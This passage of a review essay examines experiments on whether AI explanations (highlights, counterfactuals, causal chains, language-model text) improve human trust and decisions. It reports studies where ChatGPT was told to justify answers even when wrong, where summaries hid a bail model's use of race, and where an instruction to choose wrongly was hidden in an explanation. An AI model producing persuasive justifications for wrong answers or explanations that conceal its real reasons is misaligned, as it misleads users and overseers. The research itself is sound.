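A game about mushrooms gave a result more favourable to explanations. de Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues (2023), in *AI Trust*, had 211 people decide whether to eat or avoid each of 12 mushrooms, using features such as smell and cap colour and an AI's recommendation. Everyone played twice, once with an AI that was 96 per cent accurate and once with one that was 60 per cent accurate. Some players saw no explanation and some saw a LIME display of how much each feature had counted. Others saw a counterfactual, an altered version of the mushroom that would have changed the recommendation. The players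 followed the AI's recommendation this often:

| Explanation | AI with 96% accuracy | AI with 60% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| LIME | 93% | 75% |
| Counterfactual | 84% | 81% |

Players followed the good and the bad AI equally often without an explanation, but with LIME they followed the good one more and the bad one less. Explanations are supposed to have this effect, but highlights in tweets had the opposite one, making a good classifier and a mediocre one harder to tell apart.

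Players with LIME followed the accurate AI more often, which implies that they made better decisions. Each mushroom had only two possible answers, so how often players followed the AI limits how often they could have been right. If the AI was right about 96 per cent of the mushrooms they saw, players with LIME were right between 89 and 97 per cent of the time, and players without an explanation between 80 and 88 per cent. These limits are approximate because each game had only 12 mushrooms, so the AI's actual accuracy may have differed from 96 per cent.

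De Brito Duarte and colleagues warn that explanations can cause over-reliance on a poor system. They base this on their questionnaire, in which LIME raised stated trust whether the AI was good or bad. But players with LIME followed the bad AI less, which suggests otherwise. The AI's accuracy affected stated trust more than LIME did, changing the average by 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.5 for LIME.

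The team also varied the risk. In the high-risk version, a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character, while in the low-risk version the character fell ill only after eating three. Higher risk lowered stated trust in the bad AI but not in the good one, and it had no detectable effect on how often players followed either. A character's death in a game may matter too little to players to show how people behave when the stakes are real.

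The result probably differs from that of the tweet experiment partly because most people can judge a tweet but know little about mushrooms. Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, argue that explanations affect trust mainly when people cannot easily tell whether an output is right. They gave 162 people classification tasks that were hard to judge, with help from a system that answered at random. Explanations that justified whatever answer the system gave made people trust it more and adopt its answers more often. The mushroom players, by contrast, found out after every choice whether it was good. This may have helped them learn when to ignore the AI, which would fit Berger and colleagues' argument about feedback.

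### Whether there is a threshold

None of these experiments identifies an accuracy above which explanations stop helping. The mushroom game compared two levels of accuracy and the tweet experiment three, which are too few and too widely spaced to locate a threshold. De Brito Duarte and colleagues themselves question whether 60 per cent is low enough to count as untrustworthy.

A single accuracy threshold is unlikely, because the value of a person's help depends on how good that person is at the task. In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining a person with an AI reduced performance when the AI was the better of the two (g = −0.54) and improved it when the person was better (g = 0.46). They describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people did two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73 per cent accurate on both. On fake hotel reviews,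 people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone. The AI's accuracy therefore could not have predicted by itself whether adding a person would help.

In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) propose a threshold for the correlation between a person's mistakes and the AI's, above which no rule for combining their answers and confidence scores can beat the better partner. They also show that the gain can never exceed the better partner's error rate, which is 3 percentage points for a system with 0.97 accuracy. The threshold is harder to apply to such systems. Their simple formula holds for partners who are only slightly better than chance, and it gives a higher threshold as accuracy rises, but they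 conclude that near-perfect partners can gain from combining their answers only if their mistakes barely overlap.

Users may set their own confidence thresholds for trusting an AI. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used the AI's confidence score, 27 per cent described a level below which they tended to distrust it, usually between 80 and 100 per cent. One accepted the AI's answer whenever its confidence exceeded 85 per cent. This saves effort and is usually right, but the user also accepts every mistake the AI makes above the threshold.

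Joint accuracy may greatly understate the importance of those rare mistakes, because the formula counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the 30 mistakes in 1,000 posts are all threats of violence that the program passed as harmless. Highlights help the moderator catch nine more of them, but also send 48 harmless posts for an unnecessary second review. Joint accuracy falls by almost 4 points, yet the highlights are worthwhile if missing a threat is more than about five times as bad as an unnecessary review.

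Highlights could help people catch mistakes that the system makes with high confidence, which a confidence score cannot flag. Bansal and colleagues' experiment included only one such mistake in each set of 50 reviews, so it could show very little about whether highlights help in these cases.

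## Whether the trouble is that highlights are statistical and not causal

Papenmeier and colleagues suggest, in a single sentence, why even faithful highlights might disappoint people. The highlights on their accurate classifier rest on "statistical rather than causal relations", they write, whereas people assume that a program reasons as they do. If this is why trust fell, highlights contain the wrong kind of information, and neither a more faithful method nor a more accurate model would help.

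The complaint also extends to other explanation methods. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which reviews research on causality and explainable AI, identifies a group of publications that describe causality as missing from current methods.

### The argument and its sources

Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. When people ask why something happened, they want a cause, and usually a contrast: why this and not that?
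2. A highlighting explanation reports associations that the model learned from its training data.
3. These associations either clash with the reasons a person expected or leave the reason unsaid.
4. The person therefore understands the system no better than before.
5. Trust depends on understanding, so trust does not grow either.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws on a survey of more than 250 publications about how people explain things. Miller concludes that people usually ask why an event happened instead of some other event they had in mind, and that they expect one or two well-chosen causes, not a complete list. A statistical generalisation doesn't satisfy them unless it comes with a cause. In Miller's example, a student asks why they got only 50 per cent in an exam. It doesn't help to tell them that most students got about 50 per cent. It would be better to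 explain why the whole class did badly, and better still to explain why this student got this mark.

If a moderator learns from the colouring of "idiot" only that posts with this word are usually offensive, the highlight resembles the teacher's first answer. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about people refused a loan by an AI system, who care less about feature weights than about "why me?" and "what could I change?".

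Philosophers disagree about whether every causal explanation involves a contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes that Ruben doubts it and thinks traditional theories can deal with contrasts anyway. But the argument depends only on a claim about what people usually want from an explanation, and Miller's evidence for that claim is mostly psychological.

The fifth step is the least secure. Miller calls the link from explanation to understanding to trust the field's "running hypothesis", but one experiment in the survey counts against it. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. Complete but partly incorrect explanations improved people's understanding of how the program worked but reduced their trust in it.

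### Three meanings of "causal"

Whether highlights are causal depends on which causes we mean. The linear model described earlier labels "you are a complete idiot today" as offensive with a probability of 0.90, and its display highlights "idiot" and "complete". "Complete" is the more instructive of the two words.

One question is what causes a reader to find the post offensive. The word "complete" offends nobody, but suppose it has a weight of +0.7 because it often came just before an insult in the training tweets. Colouring it then shows an association but not a cause of offence.

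Anyone who can run the program can test what caused its output by deleting words. Deleting "complete" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.82, and deleting "idiot" lowers it to 0.40, which flips the label. Both words are therefore causes of the program's score.

A third possibility is an explanation that sounds causal but doesn't describe how the model works. A moderator might suppose that the program coloured "complete" because the word turns a mild insult into a total one. That is a reasonable reading of the English, but the model has no such rule and would add the same 0.7 for "complete" in "the complete works of Shakespeare".

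The second step of the argument is therefore true of causes in the world but mostly false of causes of the system's output, which LIME tests directly by deleting words. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, an article about AI in healthcare, still warns against interpreting LIME's results as causal. This warning is reasonable because LIME's simplified model can misstate the effect of any particular deletion.

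L2X does not measure the effect of deleting a word, but the words it chose were usually enough to produce the accurate classifier's label. In Papenmeier and colleagues' fidelity test, a single chosen word reproduced that label for 97 per cent of the tweets, compared with 58 per cent for a single random word.

Confusing the two kinds of cause can have serious consequences in medicine. In CHAI's example, a program warns that a patient is at risk of sepsis, and an explanation lists low blood pressure as the main factor. A doctor may conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop. That could well be true, but the explanation shows only that the low reading raised the program's estimate of the risk. CHAI also describes a program that correctly classified a brain scan as cancerous. ReX, an explanation method that looks for parts of an image that are sufficient to cause the label, showed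 that the program had relied on the patient's eyeball, which did not cause the tumour.

In an example from Miller's survey, someone draws a ball from a bag of red balls. "All the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer to "Why is this ball red?", because it leaves out that somebody painted it. But it is a good answer to "Why did a red ball come out of the bag?", because the contents of the bag did cause that. Similarly, a large weight for "idiot" is a poor answer to why a post is offensive but a good answer to why the program labelled it offensive. An engineer debugging the program wants to know why it applied the label, while a moderator deciding whether to remove the post probably wants to know why the post is offensive.

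### What the tweet experiment can support

Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment had no group that saw causal explanations, so it could not test whether such explanations would have raised trust. Their remark is an after-the-fact interpretation of the drop, and their results give it little support.

Random highlights lowered trust in the accurate classifier as much as faithful ones did, although random words reflect no learned association. This result is compatible with the argument, since neither kind of highlight identified what made a text offensive. It is equally compatible with the simpler idea that people dislike seeing odd words coloured, whatever the colours mean.

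A stronger objection is that faithful highlights lowered trust in the accurate classifier but left average trust in the classifier with an accuracy of 0.76 unchanged. The highlights were equally statistical in both cases, so that alone cannot explain the difference.

The highlights also provided some contrast. With only two labels, the natural question is why the program chose "offensive" rather than "not offensive". Words that push towards one label push away from the other, so the highlights at least partly explained that choice. They could not explain other contrasts a moderator might have in mind, such as why the program flagged this post but passed a similar one yesterday.

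Miller's survey also suggests an explanation for the drop that has nothing to do with statistics. People mostly ask for explanations when something surprises them, and they expect a speaker not to tell them what they already know. Miller warns that a program that explains every decision unprompted may become more distracting over time, as its users learn how it behaves. An accurate classifier seldom surprises anyone. Colouring "idiot" in an obvious insult gives the moderator an explanation they didn't ask for, and so would a display that named the true cause of offence.

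### Causal explanations put to the test

A proper test would give some people causal explanations and others explanations based on statistical associations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) comes close, although its explanations were sentences and diagrams instead of highlights. Its 120 participants watched clips of a program that had learned by trial and error to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. In three of the four groups, participants could ask why the program had taken one action or why it had not taken another.

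One group received "relevant variable" explanations, the nearest equivalent to highlights, which said that an action was likely to increase some quantity in the game. Another received causal explanations, which traced a chain from the action to the program's goal. One example is that the program built supply depots rather than barracks because it needed more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. A third group received a more detailed causal chain, and a fourth received no explanation.

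Everyone then predicted the program's next move in eight new clips. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so a person who never guessed would score 8 out of 16. These were the average scores:

| Explanation | Score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.5 |
| Relevant variables | 9.0 |
| Detailed causal chain | 10.2 |
| Causal chain | 10.9 |

People shown causal chains scored about two points higher than those shown relevant variables (interval 0.1 to 3.8). This is good evidence for the first four steps, at least in a game. People learned something useful from the causes but almost nothing from the associations. Those shown the detailed version did not score significantly higher than those shown relevant variables or no explanation, which fits Miller's view that people want a few selected causes.

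The four groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the program, whether they rated their confidence in it or its predictability, reliability or safety. Average ratings were somewhat higher with causal chains, and with 30 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The paper suggests that trust may need longer to develop, or that the program may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, people who understood it better had no reason to trust it more.

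The causal explanations told people the program's goal as well as the effect of its action, and some of the gain may have come from this extra information. The researchers also had to draw the diagram of causes by hand before the program could learn how strong each cause was. This is practical in a game with known rules, but there is no agreed diagram of what makes a sentence offensive.

*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found a similar split between understanding and trust, and its comparison did include heatmaps. Its explanations related a program's choices to what happened in its training. Of the people who received them, 86 per cent correctly predicted the program's route both times, compared with 55 per cent of those without an explanation. They were also more satisfied than people who saw heatmaps (3.7 against 2.6). These explanations had the highest average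 rating on every dimension of the questionnaire except trust.

The most recent work with causal diagrams, *CausalXRL* (2026), reports high ratings for trust. Its diagrams of individual decisions received average ratings between 4.0 and 4.75 on three statements about confidence, predictability and reliability. But two of the statements were about whether the program's behaviour matched the explanations, which is closer to trust in the explanation than in the program. Every average is a multiple of one eighth, which is consistent with only about eight people having taken part. A diagram of the whole system scored lower, with an average of 3.75 for containing enough information, partly because it did not show how strongly one thing influenced another.

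Other studies separate causes from contrasts, which the first step of the argument combines. *Features of Explainability* (2022) compared causal explanations with counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the output and which some of the mushroom players saw. People found counterfactuals more satisfying and more trustworthy, but were only slightly better at predicting the AI's decisions with them. If the trouble with highlights is that they lack causes, it is odd that people trusted the causal explanations less. The ratings fit better with the idea that highlights lack a contrast, but the slight improvement in predictions hardly supports it.

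In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals with a range of values relied on the AI more than people who saw no explanation. Counterfactuals with a single value had no significant effect. The effect of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid key features of the case, because all the groups then followed the AI in most scenarios. The study compared giving counterfactuals with giving no explanation, so it does not show that counterfactuals work better than highlights.

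Evidence for the fifth step comes mainly from questionnaires that ask about both understanding and trust. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, cites a study by Shin in which explaining recommended news articles increased trust, and a better causal understanding of the explanations increased people's emotional confidence. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), a language model wrote text explaining the displays that explanation methods produce. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26. A statistical analysis attributed part of the rise in trust to the rise in understanding, but the researchers had not varied understanding separately, and they warn that the analysis does not establish a causal mechanism. People who like a text may rate both their understanding and their trust higher.

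### Reading causes into associations

The argument assumes that people notice the absence of a cause. Several experiments found that they supply one themselves.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked people to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary. In the first experiment, 93 participants considered nine factors. Some might plausibly raise a salary, such as an advanced degree. Others were more likely to result from a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment, and a few were irrelevant, such as an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary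 of at least £30,000.

Such a statement may be true of a model, but it only gives a cause of the model's output and implies nothing about what would happen to Tom's pay if he bought a plant. Yet people who read the counterfactuals recommended the actions more strongly than either of the other groups. Their ratings of how well the factors predict salary were not significantly higher than those of people who saw only the prediction. The explanations had changed their beliefs about what causes a high salary, but not about what is correlated with one.

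The exceptions were the degree and the choice between the public and private sectors, which people already thought worth recommending. The overall effect was fairly small, and the researchers made up both the factors and the explanations. Participants may have assumed that they were supposed to use the information when giving advice. But a second experiment with 271 people replicated the result. Half of them also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that a factor correlated with a higher salary may not cause it. Among those shown counterfactuals, the note reduced recommendations to about the level of people who saw only the prediction.

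These explanations were counterfactuals, the contrastive kind that proponents of the causal argument favour. They showed why the model gave one output rather than another, but people took them as explaining how things work in the real world.

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested more directly whether people know what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for programs that estimate the risk of a chronic disease. The programs were simple enough for every explanation to be perfectly faithful, so any misunderstanding came from the reader. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

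One explanation was a bar chart of how much each feature mattered to the program overall, which is similar to highlighting. It was easy to read, and 68 per cent of people judged the first kind of statement correctly with it, compared with 53 per cent with counterfactuals. But the chart showed only how important a feature was, not whether a higher value raised or lowered the risk. When people were asked whether increasing a person's body mass index and insulin would increase their predicted risk, the correct answer was that they could not tell. Only 39 per cent answered this kind of question correctly with counterfactuals, little better than picking one of the three answers at random, and significantly fewer did with the bar chart.

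People who drew an unjustified conclusion were also more confident than those who recognised that they couldn't tell. Many were probably relying on their knowledge that a high body mass index is associated with disease. Their conclusion about the program may have been right, but the chart did not support it. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because each explanation had only one question of each kind and people may avoid answering "cannot infer" because it feels like giving up. Xuan and colleagues did not measure trust.

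### Trust in an explanation that hides the cause

Explanations that leave out causes can also raise trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, built a program that judged whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. It was about 83 per cent accurate, and it used race and gender, which the law students in the study had said it should not. The researchers then summarised the program in simple rules, chosen to reproduce its outputs while mentioning whichever features the researchers wanted.

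They could do this because features are correlated. Suppose that a forbidden feature P and a permitted feature D have the same value in every real case. The program labels a defendant risky if P ≥ 0, but the explanation gives the rule as D ≥ 0. The two rules agree on every real case, so a test that only compares outputs on those cases gives the explanation perfect fidelity. Changing P while holding D fixed would expose the difference, because the program's output could change but the explanation's would not. The explanation is statistical in the more damaging sense because it does not identify what caused the output.

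Forty-one of the law students saw either the program's actual rules or one of three summaries, and answered whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it:

| What people saw | Match with the program's outputs | Would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The actual rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary with race, gender and criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary without any of these | 97.3% | 70% |
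| Summary with criminal history but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, the two features that the students most wanted a program to use. People trusted the program least when they saw its actual rules, which fully described what caused each output, and most when they saw a summary that left out the objectionable causes and named acceptable ones. Each group had only about ten people, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

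The researchers warned every participant that the explanations were correlational, not causal. The warning evidently didn't stop people from assuming that a program ignored race if the summary didn't mention it. Since everyone received the warning, we can't tell from the study whether it had a smaller effect. Tešić and Hahn's note worked better, perhaps because it named the specific mistake and appeared again before each question. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that explaining what causes a program's outputs might solve the problem. It probably would here, by lowering trust in an untrustworthy program.

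### The same labels with different words highlighted

These summaries described a whole program. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found something similar with highlighted words. They asked 600 people to decide from short biographies whether someone was a professor or a teacher, with a small payment for each correct answer. One group saw only the AI's recommendation, and the other two also saw highlights from LIME.

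The researchers trained two linear classifiers on separate vocabularies. One used words relevant to the job, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The other used words associated with gender, including "husband" and "wife" but also "dance" and "engineering". They then picked 14 biographies on which both classifiers made the same recommendation with similar confidence. The two groups with highlights therefore received identical advice and differed only in which words were coloured.

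Average accuracy was 59.5 per cent without highlights, 56.9 per cent with highlighted job words and 58.0 per cent with highlighted gender words. None of the differences was statistically significant. By a rough calculation, each has a margin of error of about 2.7 points, so neither kind of highlight is likely to have raised accuracy by much more than a point.

The highlights did affect whether people followed the advice. *When Should Humans Override AI?*, Gallaga's article about the study from the University of Texas, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the highlights showed gender words than when they showed job words. They suspected bias and rated the AI as less fair. But they overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, and neither kind of highlight made them better at telling the two apart.

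The suspicion did affect fairness. The AI's mistakes in the study all followed a stereotype, with female professors labelled as teachers and male teachers labelled as professors. When gender words were highlighted, people labelled women as professors more often, whether or not the women were professors, and the gap in error rates between men and women shrank. When job words were highlighted, the gap widened. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that mistakes had moved from one group to another without becoming fewer.

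The AI was right on only eight of the 14 biographies, so the result does not apply directly to an accurate system. With a system that is nearly always right, extra overrides would mostly be mistakes.

### Too little information or too much

These experiments support a rival to the causal argument, which is that people read too much into highlights rather than getting too little from them. On this reading, people treat a few coloured words as showing how the program works, then judge the program by whether that imagined reasoning seems reasonable.

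If the trouble is that highlights don't show causes, it should not matter much which associations they show. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, both kinds of highlight came from the same method applied to the same type of classifier, and the advice was identical. People still treated the advice differently depending on whether the highlighted words seemed a proper basis for the decision. In the bail study, participants' trust also depended largely on whether they saw race and gender, and their written reasons confirmed this.

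On the rival reading, moderators who saw an odd word coloured in a tweet concluded that the program had a poor grasp of offensive language. That could explain, without reference to causes, why random and faithful highlights reduced trust in the accurate classifier equally. This reading is close to the idea of expectation mismatch, but it places the mistake in what people infer from the mismatch. The inference is usually unwarranted for a classifier that is right 97 per cent of the time, because a word that looks odd to a person can still predict the label very well.

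People may still benefit from learning causes. The StarCraft players' predictions improved with causal chains and hardly at all with associations, which the rival reading does not explain. The causal argument therefore explains reasonably well why highlights teach people little about a system, but it explains trust much less well. Better understanding did not reliably increase trust in the experiments with game-playing programs, and in the bail study a full account of the program's rules destroyed trust.

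Both readings may be right, for different people or for the same person at different times. Someone who wants a cause and sees only an association will often make up a causal story. The rating charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' hiring study made people feel they understood more without making them better at noticing the algorithm's errors, as one would expect if that feeling came from such a story.

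The remedies differ, however. If people lack causes, designers should add them, and counterfactuals are an easy way to do so because a program can generate them automatically. If people read too much into what they see, designers should state the limits of the display, as Tešić and Hahn did in their note. Adding counterfactuals without such a note may help people understand what would change the system's output but mislead them about what would change real-world outcomes.

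## Whether fuller explanations do better than highlights

Fuller explanations should do better than highlights if highlights fail because they give people too little information, and a language model can now easily write a paragraph of reasons for almost any output. In experiments that compared fuller explanations with highlights or with the AI's bare answer, people usually followed the AI more often when they had more to read, but in most cases they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The clearest exceptions involved material that people could check for themselves.

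### The same reasons as colours, charts and text

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, compared highlights with two fuller displays of the same kind of information. Participants read a table of facts about a university student, such as grades and tuition debts, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. They then saw an AI's prediction and could change their answer. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases.

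One group saw only the prediction. For another, the program coloured facts in the table red or green according to how they had influenced it. A third group saw these influences as a bar chart, and a fourth read a text about them. The analysis covers 283 people, with 63 to 74 in each group. When the AI disagreed with someone's first answer, that person switched to the AI's answer 43 per cent of the time. The display made a large difference:

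| Explanation | Odds of switching, relative to no explanation | 95% interval | Time on the final decision, relative to no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 1.5 | 0.6 to 3.4 | 1.9 |
| Bar chart | 4.9 | 1.2 to 20.7 | 3.2 |
| Text | 6.5 | 2.0 to 21.7 | 4.0 |

Odds ratios can make a change in behaviour look larger than it is. Someone who would otherwise switch in one case out of three would switch in about three out of four with text. The intervals are also very wide, so the relative ranking of text and bar charts means little.

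Text explanations were persuasive whether or not the AI was right. People with no experience of AI switched to its answer 77 per cent of the time when it was right and they were wrong, and 73 per cent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. People with some experience were more discerning and switched less often, at 51 and 37 per cent. Spillner and colleagues concluded that no format was very helpful for telling good advice from bad.

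The groups with highlights or no explanation took part in a first round, in which the researchers chose the AI's predictions by hand and worked out suitable colours afterwards. The groups with charts or texts took part in a second round, which used a real model. Some of the gap between highlights and text may therefore come from this difference between the rounds rather than from the format.

Many people also hardly read the explanations. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87 per cent missed it. The AI had agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, so they had little reason to read it. Across the study, people spent about half as long on the final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. An accurate AI will usually agree with a competent user, so most of its explanations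 may go unread, however detailed they are.

### Highlights chosen by people

A display could also improve by marking better words. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, first asked 40 people to answer questions about short passages and to justify their answers by either highlighting words or writing a reason. The participants' highlights overlapped by only 21 per cent with those from two computational methods, which were more scattered. Of the 82 written reasons, 60 only copied or paraphrased the passage, so most were no fuller than highlights.

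Another 136 people then judged an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. They saw highlights made by people or by one of the two methods, text written by people or by ChatGPT, or no explanation. They found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones, but their performance did not differ significantly between the seven versions. People who saw the lowest-rated machine highlights scored highest. With about 19 people per version, that ranking could easily be due to chance, but it gives no sign that higher-rated highlights led to better judgements. Bansal and colleagues found the same with hand-picked highlights.

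A sensible highlight can do harm by making a wrong answer look well supported. For example, one question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, the title was Khagan, but the AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty". The display highlighted the words "posthumously declared", which come just before that phrase and fit the question.

The researchers told ChatGPT to write explanations of why the given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. Pafla and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a better explanation of a wrong answer makes the mistake harder to catch.

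### Reasons written by language models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether written explanations improve decisions. Half of their 320 participants predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a pupil would pass a course. Participants saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The model's predictions were right about three-quarters of the time for incomes and two-thirds for pupils.

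Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four displays. People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and the persuasive style had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme style had a smaller effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

Participants learned the correct answer after every case. Berger and colleagues had argued that people need such feedback to benefit from explanations, but it did not produce a benefit here.

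Marusich and colleagues also describe an experiment by Martens and colleagues that turned displays of feature importance into short stories. General users found the stories more convincing than the displays about nine times out of ten, and tended to understand the model's reasoning much better with them. The stories therefore supplied something the displays had left out, but they did not change how often people's decisions agreed with the AI's.

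A field experiment with real decisions had similar results. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues had evaluators screen proposals for social projects. Some worked unaided, some saw a language model's recommendation to advance or reject each proposal, and some saw the same recommendation with a written justification. The justifications made evaluators follow the AI more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone.

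Two versions of the study differ on whether recommendations with justifications helped evaluators. In the conference paper's abstract, both groups with AI did better than unaided evaluators. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version in which only the recommendations without justifications led to an improvement. That version involved 228 experienced evaluators and entries to a competition run by MIT Solve. Evaluators who read justifications were especially likely to follow wrong advice to reject a proposal.

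"Wrong" here means that an independent expert panel would have advanced the proposal. But experts can also misjudge unusual ideas, and nobody finds out how a rejected project would have turned out. The result is therefore good evidence that written reasons made people defer, but weaker evidence that people lost good projects as a result. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) nevertheless cites it as a reason to omit justifications when people screen ideas.

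### Doctors and patients

Expertise may affect whether people can use a written reason. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first reported the *Nature Medicine* experiment mentioned above, which tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians. Some participants saw only the AI's diagnosis of a skin condition, while others also saw pictures of similar cases or an explanation by a language model.

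DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that when the AI was right, written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4 per cent, more than the bare diagnosis or the similar pictures did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with written explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone. HospiMedica adds that people often judged vague or generic reasons more convincing. One would expect this if people were judging how a text sounded, because a vague reason is hard to contradict.

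The physicians' accuracy improved by 17.7 per cent with written explanations and by 25.8 per cent with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring the physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy. A physician can compare a claim about a mole's edge or colour with the picture and with past cases. Most lay people can see the same picture but don't know what the claim should lead them to expect.

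### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

The most striking figures against written explanations come from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*. An earlier part of this work, described above, found no gain in accuracy when people saw an explanation after the AI's answer. For the next part, 100 people each solved ten puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel of a visual pattern. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. These were the results, in per cent:

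| What people saw | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6 |
| AI's answer | 53.5 |
| Answer and heatmap | 55.0 |
| Answer and written explanation | 57.0 |
| Answer and probabilities | 60.5 |

When the AI was wrong, people who read an explanation rejected its answer and found the right one in 13 of 80 cases (16.2 per cent), compared with 30 of 80 (37.5 per cent) for people who saw the model's probabilities. Each group had 20 people, and each person saw four of the AI's mistakes.

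The first version of the paper, from April 2026, describes the differences in recovery as highly significant. However, it gives the same test result for recovery as for overall accuracy, both here and in the experiment on law questions below. Two different measures are very unlikely to produce identical results twice, so the accuracy result was probably reported for recovery by mistake. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) compares this version with the revision of 18 August. The recovery rates are the same in both, but the revision gives p = .055 for the differences between the four groups with AI, just short of significance. The revision also drops the word "persuasion" and concludes that no single kind of support works best everywhere.

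The revised reading is safer, though a p-value of .055 doesn't show that the groups were equal. Probabilities may also help with these puzzles because the display gave one for every possible answer, so people could see which answer came second when the AI's first choice was wrong. This is useful in a different way from a written reason, and it may explain some of the recoveries.

Even at face value, the figures would favour written explanations over probabilities if the AI were accurate enough. People with written explanations followed 84.2 per cent of the AI's correct answers, compared with 75.8 per cent for people with probabilities. By the joint-accuracy formula, if both groups behaved as they did in the study, written explanations would produce higher accuracy once the AI was right more than about 72 per cent of the time. The gain would come from people deferring to the AI, and they would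 still miss most of its mistakes.

The picture changed when Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people questions from the Law School Admission Test. The AI was again right 60 per cent of the time:

| What people saw | Correct answers followed | Mistakes recovered from | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
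| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Here the language model's explanations helped people accept more of the AI's right answers and correct more of its wrong ones. The group that saw these explanations was the only one to beat the AI alone, and it was statistically significantly more accurate than the other groups. This is the best evidence in these experiments that fuller explanations can improve decisions.

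One likely reason is that the explanation and the problem are both in words. If the explanation is that an argument confuses a cause with a coincidence, the reader can check the argument for that mistake. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences about rotating shapes back into a picture before checking them. Probabilities were little use for the law questions because the model usually gave its answer a very high probability, whether the answer was right or wrong.

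Each group had only 20 people, most of them with a background in science or engineering. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit from written arguments on questions from the same test, but Cohen and colleagues' participants did much worse without an explanation than Bansal and colleagues' participants, so they had more room to improve. The two results are compatible if good arguments mainly help people who would otherwise struggle with the questions, but neither experiment tested this.

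### Plans and step-by-step reasoning

Many AI systems now show the steps towards an answer, and designers can arrange these steps in different ways. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six arrangements with 50 participants. The simplest gave only an answer. Another gave a plain sequence of steps, known as a chain of thought. More elaborate ones began with a plan or split the problem into smaller ones.

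The researchers used 27 arithmetic, logic and general-knowledge problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats. They then planted one error in each of 42 pieces of reasoning. This let them compare formats without differences in the AI's accuracy affecting the results, and they knew where each error was.

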